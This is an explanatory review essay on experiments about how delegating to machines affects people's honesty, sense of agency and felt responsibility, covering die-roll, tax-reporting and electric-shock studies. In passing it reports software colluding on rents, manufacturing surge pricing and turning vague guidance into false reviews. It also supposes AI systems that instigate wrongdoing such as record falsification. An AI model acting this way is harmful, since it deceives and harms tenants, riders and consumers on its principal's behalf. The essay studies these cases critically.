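# Felt responsibility and dishonesty when people act through machines: the experiments and what they imply for joining AI-initiated wrongdoing

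## What the experiments measure and how

Psychologists and economists study whether people feel and behave differently when a machine does part of a wrongful act. The act is usually minor, such as misreporting a number for money, and the machine can be anything from a few lines of code to a large language model. This matters because people now let software choose investments, screen job applicants and set rents, and that software can break a rule for its owner's benefit even if the owner never explicitly told it to.

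The research comes from psychology and economics. Psychologists who study action investigate how people come to feel that they caused something. Their interest in wrongdoing goes back to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Economists who study honesty pay people in a way that rewards lying and measure how much they lie. Because the psychologists mostly record feelings and the economists mostly record conduct, results from one field do not apply directly to the other.

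### Control, responsibility and blame

Feeling in control, feeling responsible and being blamed often go together, but not always, so an experiment that measures only one of them is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a letting agent sets pricing software to earn as much as possible, and the software then fixes rents together with rival firms' software. The agent may feel little control over the rents, having chosen none of them, and still feel fully responsible for what the tenants pay, while the tenants will blame nobody if they never find out.

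The feeling of control is part of what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes two layers of it. The first is a background feeling of authorship that accompanies an ordinary act, such as flicking a switch, without reflection. The second is an explicit judgement, the kind people make when asked whether they did something.

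Felt responsibility is how far a person feels answerable for an outcome. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) asked participants to rate it from 0 to 100. The ratings did not simply follow the physical facts. Participants who freely pressed a key that only produced a tone rated their responsibility at 56 on average, and they still rated it at 18 when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key.

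Blame comes from other people, so researchers measure it by questioning onlookers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people judge causality and blame in chains of events where an AI system plays a part in some harm. Onlookers' answers don't show how the person who acted felt at the time.

Researchers increasingly keep these measures separate within a single study. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* had military cadets play drone operators and measured their moral decisions separately from their sense of agency. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, scanned the brains of people acting under orders and likewise treated the sense of agency and the sense of responsibility as distinct.

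### Two measures of agency

The obvious way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people played an online game in which a circle swells on the screen and the player must press the space bar to stop it before it turns red. After each round, they rated their control on a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). Psychologists call this kind of rating explicit agency. People rated their control at 69 on average when they played alone and stopped the circle themselves, but they still rated it at 32 when they merely watched the circle stop by itself and had no control. A single rating therefore means little unless it is compared with one from another condition.

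Another weakness of ratings is that someone who has just hurt another person under orders has a motive to report little control, because that makes the act look less like their own. Caspar and colleagues gave this as a reason for using a measure that doesn't involve asking participants about control.

That measure is intentional binding, also called temporal binding, which is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Limerick and colleagues describe the original 2002 experiments, in which participants used a clock to report when they moved and when the effect followed. The reported times were closer together than the actual times when the movement was voluntary, and further apart when it was involuntary.

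Le and colleagues used a method that needs no clock. When the player stopped the circle a tone sounded, and 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later the circle turned green. The player then held down the space bar for as long as the gap between the tone and the colour change had seemed to last. The score is a simple ratio:

score = reproduced time ÷ actual time

A player who holds the bar for 720 milliseconds after an 800-millisecond gap scores 0.90. A score of 1 is a perfect reproduction, and a lower score means the gap seemed shorter to the player than it was.

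The evidence for agency is the difference between a person's score and a matched baseline, a condition with the same tone and colour change in which the person does nothing. A score below 1 is not enough, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. In the first experiment by Le and colleagues, the baseline score was 1.10, and players who stopped the circle themselves, working alone, scored 0.98. At those averages, a spectator would judge an 800-millisecond gap to last 880 milliseconds, and the person who acted would judge it to last 784. Without the baseline, 0.98 would show only that players judged the interval almost accurately. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, insist on this subtraction. They add that a researcher who wants to show that some circumstance changes binding must compare the differences from baseline, since a change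 in the raw estimates could come from a change in how people judge time generally.

Researchers read a lower score as more agency because the gap shrinks when people move on purpose but not when something else moves their hand. More shrinkage therefore looks like a sign that the person registered the effect as their own doing. Other researchers dispute this reading because they have found similar shrinkage where nobody intended anything. The score may track the perception of cause and effect rather than the sense of agency.

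### Measuring dishonesty with dice

Economists' standard test of honesty is the die-roll task, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced in *Lies in Disguise*. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, which determines the payment. In one of the task's many versions, the participant reports ten rolls and earns one cent per dot reported. A fair die averages 3.5, so an honest reporter earns 35 cents on average. Someone who reports a six every time earns 60 cents, which counts as full cheating. Someone who changes two ones to fours and reports the rest truthfully gains six cents, which counts as partial cheating.

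If the rolls are private, the researcher usually cannot tell whether an individual lied. An honest person's total varies by about five cents either side of 35 through luck, so a claim of 42 proves nothing. A claim of ten sixes is strong evidence of lying, because a fair die produces ten in a row only about once in 60 million attempts. In the original version, which used a single roll, even a six could easily be honest. Luck cancels out in a group, so a hundred honest people should average within about a cent of 35. If a group of that size averages 40, some of its members lied, though the researcher cannot tell which.

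Real data show the same pattern less neatly. The 48 participants in *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reported an average of 3.98 per roll. Honest reports would contain each number about 16.7 per cent of the time. Ones made up only 10.2 per cent of the actual reports and fives 22.9 per cent, though this does not prove that any single report was a lie.

In *Preferences for truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined results from 429 experimental treatments of the task, reported in 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, although nobody could have caught them. Abeler and colleagues attribute this mainly to two preferences, for being honest and for being seen as honest. "Moral cost" is the literature's term for the discomfort people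 feel when they act against either preference and see themselves, or are seen, as dishonest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, adapted the task to machines. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others were principals, who benefited from the result but had a program, or in some experiments another person, report for them. Every participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen, adding up to 35, so the researchers could check each report against the truth and classify each person as honest, a partial cheater or a full cheater. Participants therefore had less privacy, and Köbis and colleagues note that showing the rolls on a screen tends to make people more honest, so the absolute rates of cheating are probably lower than private dice would produce. The researchers classified principals by what they asked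 the machine to report, whatever it then did.

The way a principal gives instructions matters because some instructions leave plausible deniability, which lets the principal claim, to themselves or others, that they never asked for wrongdoing. A principal who has to write the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has stated the lie explicitly, while one who turns a dial towards "maximize profit" can tell themselves that the machine chose the method. Köbis and colleagues argue that such vagueness makes cheating morally easier, and participants in their experiments cheated much more when their instructions were vaguer.

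### Taxes and electric shocks

Cheating in a die-roll task takes money from a research budget, which is hardly a victim. The tax-reporting task, which economists have used for more than four decades, comes closer to ordinary wrongdoing because cheaters keep money that would otherwise go to a charity. In the version that Köbis and colleagues ran, participants first earned money by sorting odd and even numbers quickly and accurately. They then had to declare their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. A person who has earned a dollar keeps 65 cents by declaring all of it, 82.5 cents by declaring half and the whole dollar by declaring nothing. The researchers measure honesty as the share of income declared. They know what each person earned, so they don't have to infer cheating from group averages.

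The electric-shock task of Caspar and colleagues has no machine partner or delegate. Two participants sat face to face, and one could press a key that gave the other a painful shock and earned the presser five pence. In a separate group, the key took five pence from the other person instead of shocking them. In one condition the presser chose freely. In the other, the experimenter stood beside her and ordered her on each trial either to deliver the shock or to hold back. Each key press produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the presser's written estimate of that delay was the binding measure. The participants swapped roles halfway through, so everyone both gave and received harm. Using real harm answers an old complaint about Milgram's experiments, that some volunteers may have guessed an actor was faking the pain.

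The shock task measures how it feels to carry out an order, not willingness to obey. In the second of their two experiments, Caspar and colleagues asked participants how often they *would* have disobeyed if they could have. The die-roll and tax tasks, by contrast, record conduct well, but researchers learn about the feelings behind it only by adding questions at the end.

### Delegate, partner, adviser, instigator

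*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) lists four roles a machine can play in wrongdoing: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. People copy a role model's bad behaviour, but the machine takes no part in what they then do. To cover wrongdoing that an AI system starts, the list needs a fifth role, the instigator, which proposes or orders the wrong and tries to get the person to help.

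| Role of the machine | Where the wrong usually starts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | With the person | Gives an instruction and collects the gain |
| Partner | With either | Acts beside the machine towards one outcome |
| Adviser | With the machine's suggestion | Decides whether to follow it in their own affairs |
| Instigator | With the machine's proposal or order | Helps, refuses or reports it |

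Evidence about one of these roles does not necessarily hold for another. A principal who wants a dishonest result has to ask for it, and can use the vagueness of the request as an excuse. When an AI system asks a person to falsify a record, the request may be perfectly clear, but the person can use the excuse that someone else thought of it. To stay honest, the principal need only give an honest instruction, while the person receiving a request has to refuse it, perhaps more than once.

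Who initiates the wrongdoing may matter. In discussing partners in crime, Köbis and colleagues cite research on bribery suggesting that people find it much easier to accept a bribe passively than to ask for one. As of 2021, they thought machines that influence people as role models or advisers were no more corrupting than humans. They worried more about machines as partners and delegates, but acknowledged that much of what they wrote about partners was speculation.

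The experiments described so far fall into different rows of the table. In the machine versions of the dice and tax tasks, the machine is a delegate. Le and colleagues gave some players a partner, a program called Bobby that could also stop the circle, but stopping the circle wrongs nobody. Only the shock task has an instigator, a human who stands beside the participant and gives orders.

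## The view that acting through a machine makes dishonesty easier

People who delegate a task to a machine can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes dishonesty easier because it can reduce the moral discomfort that keeps many people honest when they would gain from lying.

On this view, how much easier dishonesty becomes depends on how the principal gives instructions. Köbis and colleagues thought that spelling out the lie in explicit rules would feel about as bad as lying in person, whereas setting a broad goal, or picking examples for the machine to learn from, would leave the principal some deniability. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead authors, contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize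 my tax burden" and looking away.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same temptation in the holiday-rental market. The average Airbnb host is unlikely to conspire with neighbouring hosts to raise prices, but may happily use pricing software that has the same effect, perhaps even after reading a newspaper article about the problem. Köbis and colleagues cite actual cases in which ride-sharing algorithms set to maximize profit created artificial surge pricing by prompting drivers to move elsewhere, and a tool for writing "compelling" reviews turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. These cases show that a broad goal can lead to a broken rule, but not what the people who set the goal felt or whether they would have broken the rule themselves.

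### Older versions of the idea

Köbis and colleagues connect their account to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts that violate their own standards. For example, people can give the act a harmless name, hold someone else responsible for it, or keep its consequences out of mind. A principal who turns a dial to "maximize profit" can do all of these at once.

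The view also draws on experiments on willful ignorance. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the even split. Other participants knew only their own payments and could click a button, for free, to see the stranger's. For all they knew, taking the $6 might be better for the stranger too. A little under half never clicked, and generosity fell. *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, found that about 40 per cent of people avoid such easily available information. Many people seem willing to be fair when they know a choice would be unfair to someone else, but prefer not to know.

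The parallel with machines is imperfect. Dana's participants could honestly say they did not know whether anyone would lose by their choice. A principal in the die-roll task knows that the pay depends on the reported numbers, so "maximize profit" can hardly mean anything except reporting numbers that did not come up. The principal can still avoid knowing how the machine will misreport the rolls, and can avoid explicitly telling it to.

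### Studies 1 and 2

Köbis and colleagues tested the idea with four ways of reporting the same ten die rolls. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. For Study 1, they recruited 597 people online to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 150.

Participants in the first group reported the rolls themselves. Those in the second wrote six rules telling the machine what number to report for each face of the die. Those in the third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports. One set was entirely truthful, another was sometimes inflated, and the last was all sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five of the reports, to evoke the uncertainty of a programmer who has only skimmed the data. Even so, when the researchers asked a separate sample of people what a machine trained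 on each set would do, the most common answer was correct for every set.

The fourth group set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and never saw what a given position would do. The dial controlled a very simple program that took the true rolls and kept changing one at random until the total reached a target. The target was 35 at the accuracy end, 60 at the profit end and somewhere between for the other five positions. The other machines were equally real and simple, so participants were actually delegating rather than imagining it.

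Study 2 used the same design with 801 participants, except that those offered a machine could turn it down and report the rolls themselves. The figures below for Study 2 cover the control group, who had no machine, and the people who chose to delegate.

| How the participant reported | Honest, both studies | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
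| Explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choice of training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

This is strong evidence of its kind. Köbis and colleagues predicted in advance that honesty would be lower with the training data and the dial than with self-reports and explicit rules, and both studies confirmed it. In Study 1, 68 per cent of participants using the training data or the dial asked for some cheating, against 15 per cent of the others. In Study 2 the figures were 68 and 9 per cent. These vaguer interfaces also moved people towards full cheating, not just small exaggerations. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist at the University of Milan who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American, in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, that it was "well executed". She said, much as Köbis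 and colleagues do, that lying damages people's self-image, and that the damage may be smaller when they only nudge another person or a machine towards the lie.

### The drop nobody predicted

The fall in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules does not fit this explanation well, and Köbis and colleagues say they did not anticipate it. A person who writes a false rule has no deniability. If having to spell out a lie is what deters people, rule-writers should have been about as honest as people reporting in person. In both studies, they were roughly five times as likely to cheat.

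Vagueness cannot be the only cause. Rahwan suggests that doing a thing feels different from delegating it, even when the instruction is plain. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, she compares shoplifting in person with sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item. It may also matter that someone lying in person has to lie again on every roll, with the true number on the screen, whereas a rule-writer decides once for all rolls. Some of the apparent cheating may also be error, since most people have never programmed anything, and a participant who fills in one of six unfamiliar boxes wrongly counts as a partial cheater if the mistake raises the total. I would be surprised if mistakes explained a drop of 20 points, but the design does not rule out that they contributed.

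Deniability can explain at most 60 of the 80 points of honesty lost between reporting in person and setting the dial, because the other 20 disappear before the instructions become vague. The true figure may be lower because, as Engelmann and colleagues object, writing six rules, picking one of three datasets and moving a slider differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference caused the drop. Plain language also lets principals be as vague as they like, yet in a later experiment only about a quarter of them asked for cheating that way, about the same share as with explicit rules. An interface that imposes vagueness may increase dishonesty far more than one that only permits it.

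### Does the dial exaggerate cheating?

"Honest" means something different in each row of the table. People reporting in person counted as honest if all ten of their reports matched the rolls, and those who wrote rules counted as honest if all six of their rules did too. Those who trained the machine counted as honest if they chose the truthful examples. Those who used the dial counted as honest only if they set it to "maximize accuracy", at one end. The other end counted as full cheating, and the five positions in between counted as partial cheating.

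Someone who set the dial at random would choose the honest position one time in seven, or 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the share of honest participants that Köbis and colleagues found. A random choice among the three training sets would be honest a third of the time. Judged only by the number of honest participants, the dial result looks the same as if people had not cared where they set it.

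The rest of the distribution shows that they did care. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, puts dishonesty with the dial at over 84 per cent and says that between a third and a half of that was full cheating. Even a third of 84 per cent is 28 per cent of the group, twice what setting the dial blindly would produce. Full cheating is also the fairest comparison across the interfaces, because it takes a deliberate extreme choice in each.

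The middle positions are harder to interpret, because a person one step from "maximize accuracy" gains about four cents but falls into the same category as a person one step from "maximize profit", who gains about 21. This standard is no stricter than the one for people reporting in person, who count as partial cheaters if they add a single dot to a single roll. But they have to think of that lie and tell it, while the dial offers five intermediate settings and doesn't mark where honesty stops. Some of the fall to 15 per cent is probably due to the options people were given rather than their morals.

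Köbis and colleagues have two replies. First, they repeated the experiment with the ends of the dial relabelled "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the result held. This answers the worry that participants misunderstood "accuracy" or saw it as a rival goal to profit, but the new dial still had seven positions, only one of them honest. The second reply is better. They repeated the analysis using the reported die rolls instead of the three categories, so that a small exaggeration counted as small, and all the main findings held.

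Engelmann and colleagues' data show roughly how large the effect is on this finer measure. Their participants used a nearly identical dial, with pence for cents, and those who saw the accuracy and profit labels earned 51 pence on average, including 16 of the 25 pence available through cheating, or 64 per cent. People who reported for themselves took about a quarter of the amount available through cheating in the die-roll experiments that Abeler and colleagues pooled. The dial does increase cheating, even if the 15 per cent figure overstates the increase. However, the higher people set the dial, the more they underestimated what it would earn them, so they had not knowingly asked for some of those pence.

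### Who chose to delegate

About half the participants in Study 2 delegated the task under each interface: 104 of 195 when they had to write rules, 103 of 201 when they could choose training data and 99 of 200 when they could set the dial. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, because they would seek deniability.

The analysis of cheating in Study 2 covers only people who chose to delegate, and it compares them with a control group who had no choice. That would be a serious flaw if Study 2 stood alone, since dishonest people might have been more likely to delegate. Study 1 avoids the problem by assigning everyone at random, and its results were nearly the same. If dishonest people had been more likely to delegate, those who chose to delegate in Study 2 should have cheated more than those assigned to delegate in Study 1, and they did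 not.

People seem to use an excuse when it is offered but not to go looking for one. The experiments on willed ignorance might suggest a stronger claim, and the difference affects how much extra cheating to expect. If the people who turned down the dial were as honest as the control group, about 55 per cent of everyone offered it would have been honest, not 15 per cent. In later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, everyone tried both reporting and delegating. Afterwards, 74 per cent said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

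### Small stakes and missing feelings

The most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents. Köbis and colleagues defend the die-roll task by saying that it predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But in the studies that tested this, people reported the rolls themselves. Nobody has yet shown that someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" for a few cents is also more likely to let software cheat on their taxes. Larger sums would increase the temptation but also the harm and the fear of being caught, so it isn't obvious how they would change the result.

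A bigger gap in the argument concerns the moral cost of cheating. The account is that a vague interface lowers this cost and that the lower cost leads people to cheat. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers measure the interface and the cheating, and infer the cost. Afterwards, they asked participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how guilty they felt about the bonus, how responsible they felt for their choices and how much control they had over the outcome. They report that these answers had no "clear interpretation". The main result is therefore evidence about how people behaved, and it remains open whether they *felt* less responsible when they cheated through a machine.

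A theory can accept the findings about how people behave and leave out the psychology. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper on what happens to cooperation when people choose AI agents to act for them, cites the experiments as evidence that the form of delegation matters. But in its model, each person's moral preferences stay fixed, and the technology changes only what people can do and what they earn by it.

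### Taking the vagueness away

The most useful test of the deniability account is by Engelmann and colleagues, who kept the dial and varied what people knew about it. It is not an independent replication, because Raluca Rilla and Iyad Rahwan worked on both this study and the Nature paper. The study built on an earlier draft of the Nature paper and appeared shortly before the final version. No outside team seems to have rerun Studies 1 and 2 since.

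The experiment had 788 participants in four groups. Half of them could see a table showing what the program would report for ten sample rolls, and the total, at whatever dial position they tried. The others saw only the dial. Half of the people with the table and half of those without it had the labels "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The rest had "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

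The table made no detectable difference to how honest people were. The average setting on the seven-point dial was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. Engelmann and colleagues had predicted that the table would make people more honest, as it should have if people cheat through machines because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do. Participants who had the table did use it. They tried an average of 7.5 settings before choosing one, against 2.8 for the rest, and were better at predicting what the program would earn them. They cheated despite having looked at the information, whereas many of Dana's participants did not look and were less generous.

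The labels did matter:

| Labels on the dial | Average setting (1–7) | Chose full honesty | Chose full cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy / profit | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| Honesty / cheating | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

The 11 per cent in the first row is close to the 12 to 16 per cent in Studies 1 and 2, so the original dial result was reproduced in a new sample. The two manipulations together suggest that a vague interface gives people a respectable description of their own act rather than keeping them ignorant of its consequences. In Bandura's terms, the effect comes from the harmless name, not the hidden consequences. Engelmann and colleagues ask what could be wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment, and a participant might have asked the same. A researcher who builds a control with that label and hands it over may seem to be giving permission to use it.

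Their questionnaire partly supports this reading. With the accuracy and profit labels, people rated a high setting as more morally permissible (3.89 on average, against 3.26) and rated themselves as more honest (4.32 against 3.85), although they had cheated more. This is what one would expect if the wording protected their self-image. But guilt was low in every group, and neither the labels nor the table changed it. Perhaps taking a few pence from a research budget is too small a wrong to reveal the effect, since people who feel little guilt to begin with have little to be relieved of.

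The second row of the table is still a problem for the deniability account. People who move a dial towards "maximize cheating" cannot plausibly deny asking for cheating, yet 70 per cent of participants moved it at least one step in that direction. Only about 25 per cent cheated when they had to write explicit rules. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the dial makes cheating easy for reasons that have little to do with deniability. One reason may be that the dial offers ready-made compromises. One participant, asked how they had decided, wrote of trying "to maximise the bonus without straying too far from accuracy". Another reason may be that turning a dial takes a single movement and never requires anyone to write down a particular false number.

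### When acting through a machine makes people behave better

In other experiments, delegation improved behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review that Iyad Rahwan also co-wrote, sets the dishonesty results beside evidence that people made fairer offers in bargaining games when they acted through an agent they had programmed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a similar benefit in a game where a group must reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when their members programmed an agent or picked a ready-made one than when they played in person.

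Han and colleagues explain this as commitment. A player who has to fix a strategy beforehand can't abandon it in anger or disappointment at what the others have just done. Committing in advance could have the opposite effect with dice, where there is no provocation to resist and the only passing impulse it removes may be the reluctance to type a false number with the true one in view. An unfair offer also takes money from another player, whereas a false six takes it from nobody the participant can see. Writing instructions in advance was thus associated with more fairness in one setting and less honesty in the other, so the effect of a machine delegate depends on the person's temptation as well as on the interface.

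## The view that delegation matters and the machine does not

Another reading of the evidence is that people behave worse whenever they have someone or something else carry out an act for them. People had others do wrong on their behalf long before software existed, and on this reading a machine is just the newest kind of intermediary. That would explain the extra cheating under explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues did not expect. People who wrote explicit rules could not hide behind vague instructions, but they were still delegating the act.

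The view holds that delegation worsens behaviour and that the machine adds nothing. Researchers have to test the first claim by comparing people who act in person with people who act through someone else, and the second by letting people give the same instructions to a human and to a machine. Studies 1 and 2 had no human delegates, so they cannot separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of delegating at all.

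### Human intermediaries

In *Dirty work, clean hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues told people about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. Some read that the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill, and others read that it sold the drug to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. People judged the company less harshly when it had sold the drug, although patients paid more. Those who read both versions side by side judged the sale to be worse. Because the study measured onlookers' opinions, it shows why someone might want an intermediary, but not that people use one for that reason.

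*Shifting the blame* (2012), by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, reports an experiment played for real money. One player could give all four players five points each, or take nine for herself and nine for a second player and leave the other two, the recipients, with one each. She could also let the second player choose. In some versions, one of the recipients could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Recipients mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, so the first player could avoid punishment by delegating it. According to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people delegated much more often when recipients could punish. But fair outcomes were about as common as without delegation, because delegates who might be punished tended to choose more fairly.

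In Sanjiv Erat's *Avoiding lying* (2013), a sender knew something a stranger did not, and stood to earn more if the stranger believed a false message about it. The sender could send the message or leave the decision to an agent, and a sizeable share of senders left it to the agent.

Other experimenters let people choose their delegate. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber found that people picked the delegates who gave least to a third person, and that this person got less than when people decided for themselves. Gawn and Innes found that merely offering the option to delegate made people less generous. Some who would have shared the money in person hid behind the delegate instead. These results support the first claim, though the threat of punishment can keep delegates fair, and none of these experiments included a machine.

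### The same request to a person and to a machine

Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine delegates in Study 3. Each of 390 principals personally reported ten die rolls, wrote instructions for a human delegate and wrote instructions for a chatbot, in random order. One of the three, chosen at random, determined the principal's pay. The principals first watched short videos showing honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating, which made it clear that cheating was possible. Afterwards, the researchers showed principals what they had written, asked what they had meant the delegate to report for each roll, and used the answers to classify each request.

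By this measure, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the share asking for honesty was 75 per cent for one kind of delegate and 76 per cent for the other. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would request more cheating from machines than from humans, but found no significant difference (P = 0.12). If the kind of delegate made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

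Principals have a motive to understate how dishonest they meant to be, so Köbis and colleagues also had 98 people and the language model GPT-4 classify the instructions without knowing whether each was for a human or a machine. The human raters thought 40 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they read more of them as requests for partial cheating. Neither the raters nor GPT-4 found a difference between what people asked of humans and what they asked of machines.

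The design could have hidden a small difference, because each principal wrote both sets of instructions within minutes and may have reused the wording or wanted to seem consistent. Still, the result is surprising given an experiment by Alain Cohn and colleagues, in which people reporting their own results cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Perhaps principals don't feel very closely watched by an anonymous stranger who will read their instructions later.

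The tax task in Study 4 did show a small difference. The 695 principals in the analysis intended human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machine delegates to declare 82.9 per cent (P = 0.001), so the Red Cross lost less than a cent per dollar earned. Köbis and colleagues note that a drop of two percentage points would still matter to a tax authority. Again, neither raters nor GPT-4 could detect the difference in the instructions.

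The researchers recruited 993 people and excluded 257 for writing nonsensical instructions. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the task and asked the delegate to apply the tax or change its rate. This is a large share, but everyone who remained had written to both kinds of delegate, so the exclusions could not have put more dishonest people in one group than in the other.

These effects are small compared with the others in the same research. Imposing a vague interface raised the share of people who asked for cheating by up to 60 percentage points. Replacing a human delegate with a machine changed that share by about one point in the dice task, and changed declared income by about two points in the tax task. When people write their instructions in ordinary language, the view that the machine hardly matters is close to right.

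This view does less well when people don't write instructions. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose a delegate by looking at its past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, much as Hamman and colleagues would have predicted, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If a machine were just another intermediary, the same record should have been equally attractive in either. One possible explanation is that principals felt they were knowingly hiring a liar when they chose a person who always reported sixes, but only picking a convenient setting when they chose a program that did the same.

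### Sharing a decision with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) measured feelings as well as choices. They recruited 399 people in Jena, mostly students, and had some of them choose between two ways of dividing money. The equal split gave everyone €10. The selfish split gave €12 to each person on the deciding side and €2 to a recipient who had no say.

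Some participants decided alone. Others decided alongside a second person, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second person's choice, and that person still received the money. The computer chose the selfish split as often as a randomly selected participant in the all-human version had, and everyone knew this, so participants had the same reason to expect a selfish choice from the computer as from a person.

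Earlier experiments had suggested that sharing a decision makes people more selfish. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite one by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which 65 per cent of people chose the selfish option when a second person also had to agree to it, against 26 per cent of those who decided alone. A common explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible when others could also act. Kirchkamp and Strobel expected less diffusion when people shared a decision with a computer, because a computer has no free will and cannot feel guilt, which makes it harder to share blame with.

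They did not find this. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. When they shared it with a computer, they felt about two points less responsible than with another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent interval: nine points less to four points more). Guilt differed by less than a point between the human and the computer partner. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and least common among people deciding alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

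The result for responsibility is fairly convincing, because the experiment detected the effect of sharing and the interval rules out a large difference between partners. The other results are weaker, because each version had only about 60 people making active choices and the experiment could have missed moderate differences in guilt or selfishness. The interval for guilt ran from about ten points less with a computer to twelve points more.

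One rating did depend on the partner. People felt 19 points more responsible for the second person's earnings when a computer was choosing on that person's behalf, which makes sense, since that person could no longer look after their own interests. This may be why an earlier conference abstract, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", while the later paper reports no effect of the machine on responsibility for the outcome. The computer here was a partner rather than a delegate, and a person who instructs a delegate has usually done more to bring about the wrong than someone who casts one of two votes.

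### When people program the machine in advance

Research on self-driving cars counts against the claim that delegation makes people behave worse. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reports that 1,225 volunteers took part. The volunteers programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did when they were driving themselves. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to the immediate selfish reward being less salient during programming.

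In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Jonathan Gratch explains that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to think machine representatives might make people more selfish. That prediction was reasonable if a machine is just another intermediary, but it was wrong for this task.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes another study led by de Melo, in which people treated others more fairly when they acted through machines. But they were just as fair without a machine when they stated beforehand what they would do in every situation that might arise. It seems that planning ahead made them fairer, and that programming a machine was one way to get them to plan.

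The same question applies to the group experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could put zero, two or four into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Eight of the 12 groups that played in person reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 whose members chose a ready-made program to play for them and seven of the eight whose members customised one. The gap is encouraging, but it would have almost disappeared if two more of the in-person groups had succeeded.

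Fernández Domingos and colleagues contrast their result with research in which people chose selfish human delegates. However, their own experiment had no human delegates, and they also cite work by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani in which delegation to people helped groups reach a similar target. A cooperative delegate, whether a person or a program, is useful when everyone loses if the group falls short, but a stingy one is more useful when the principal can keep whatever the recipient doesn't get. The difference between the experiments may therefore be due entirely to the games people played, rather than to the use of machines.

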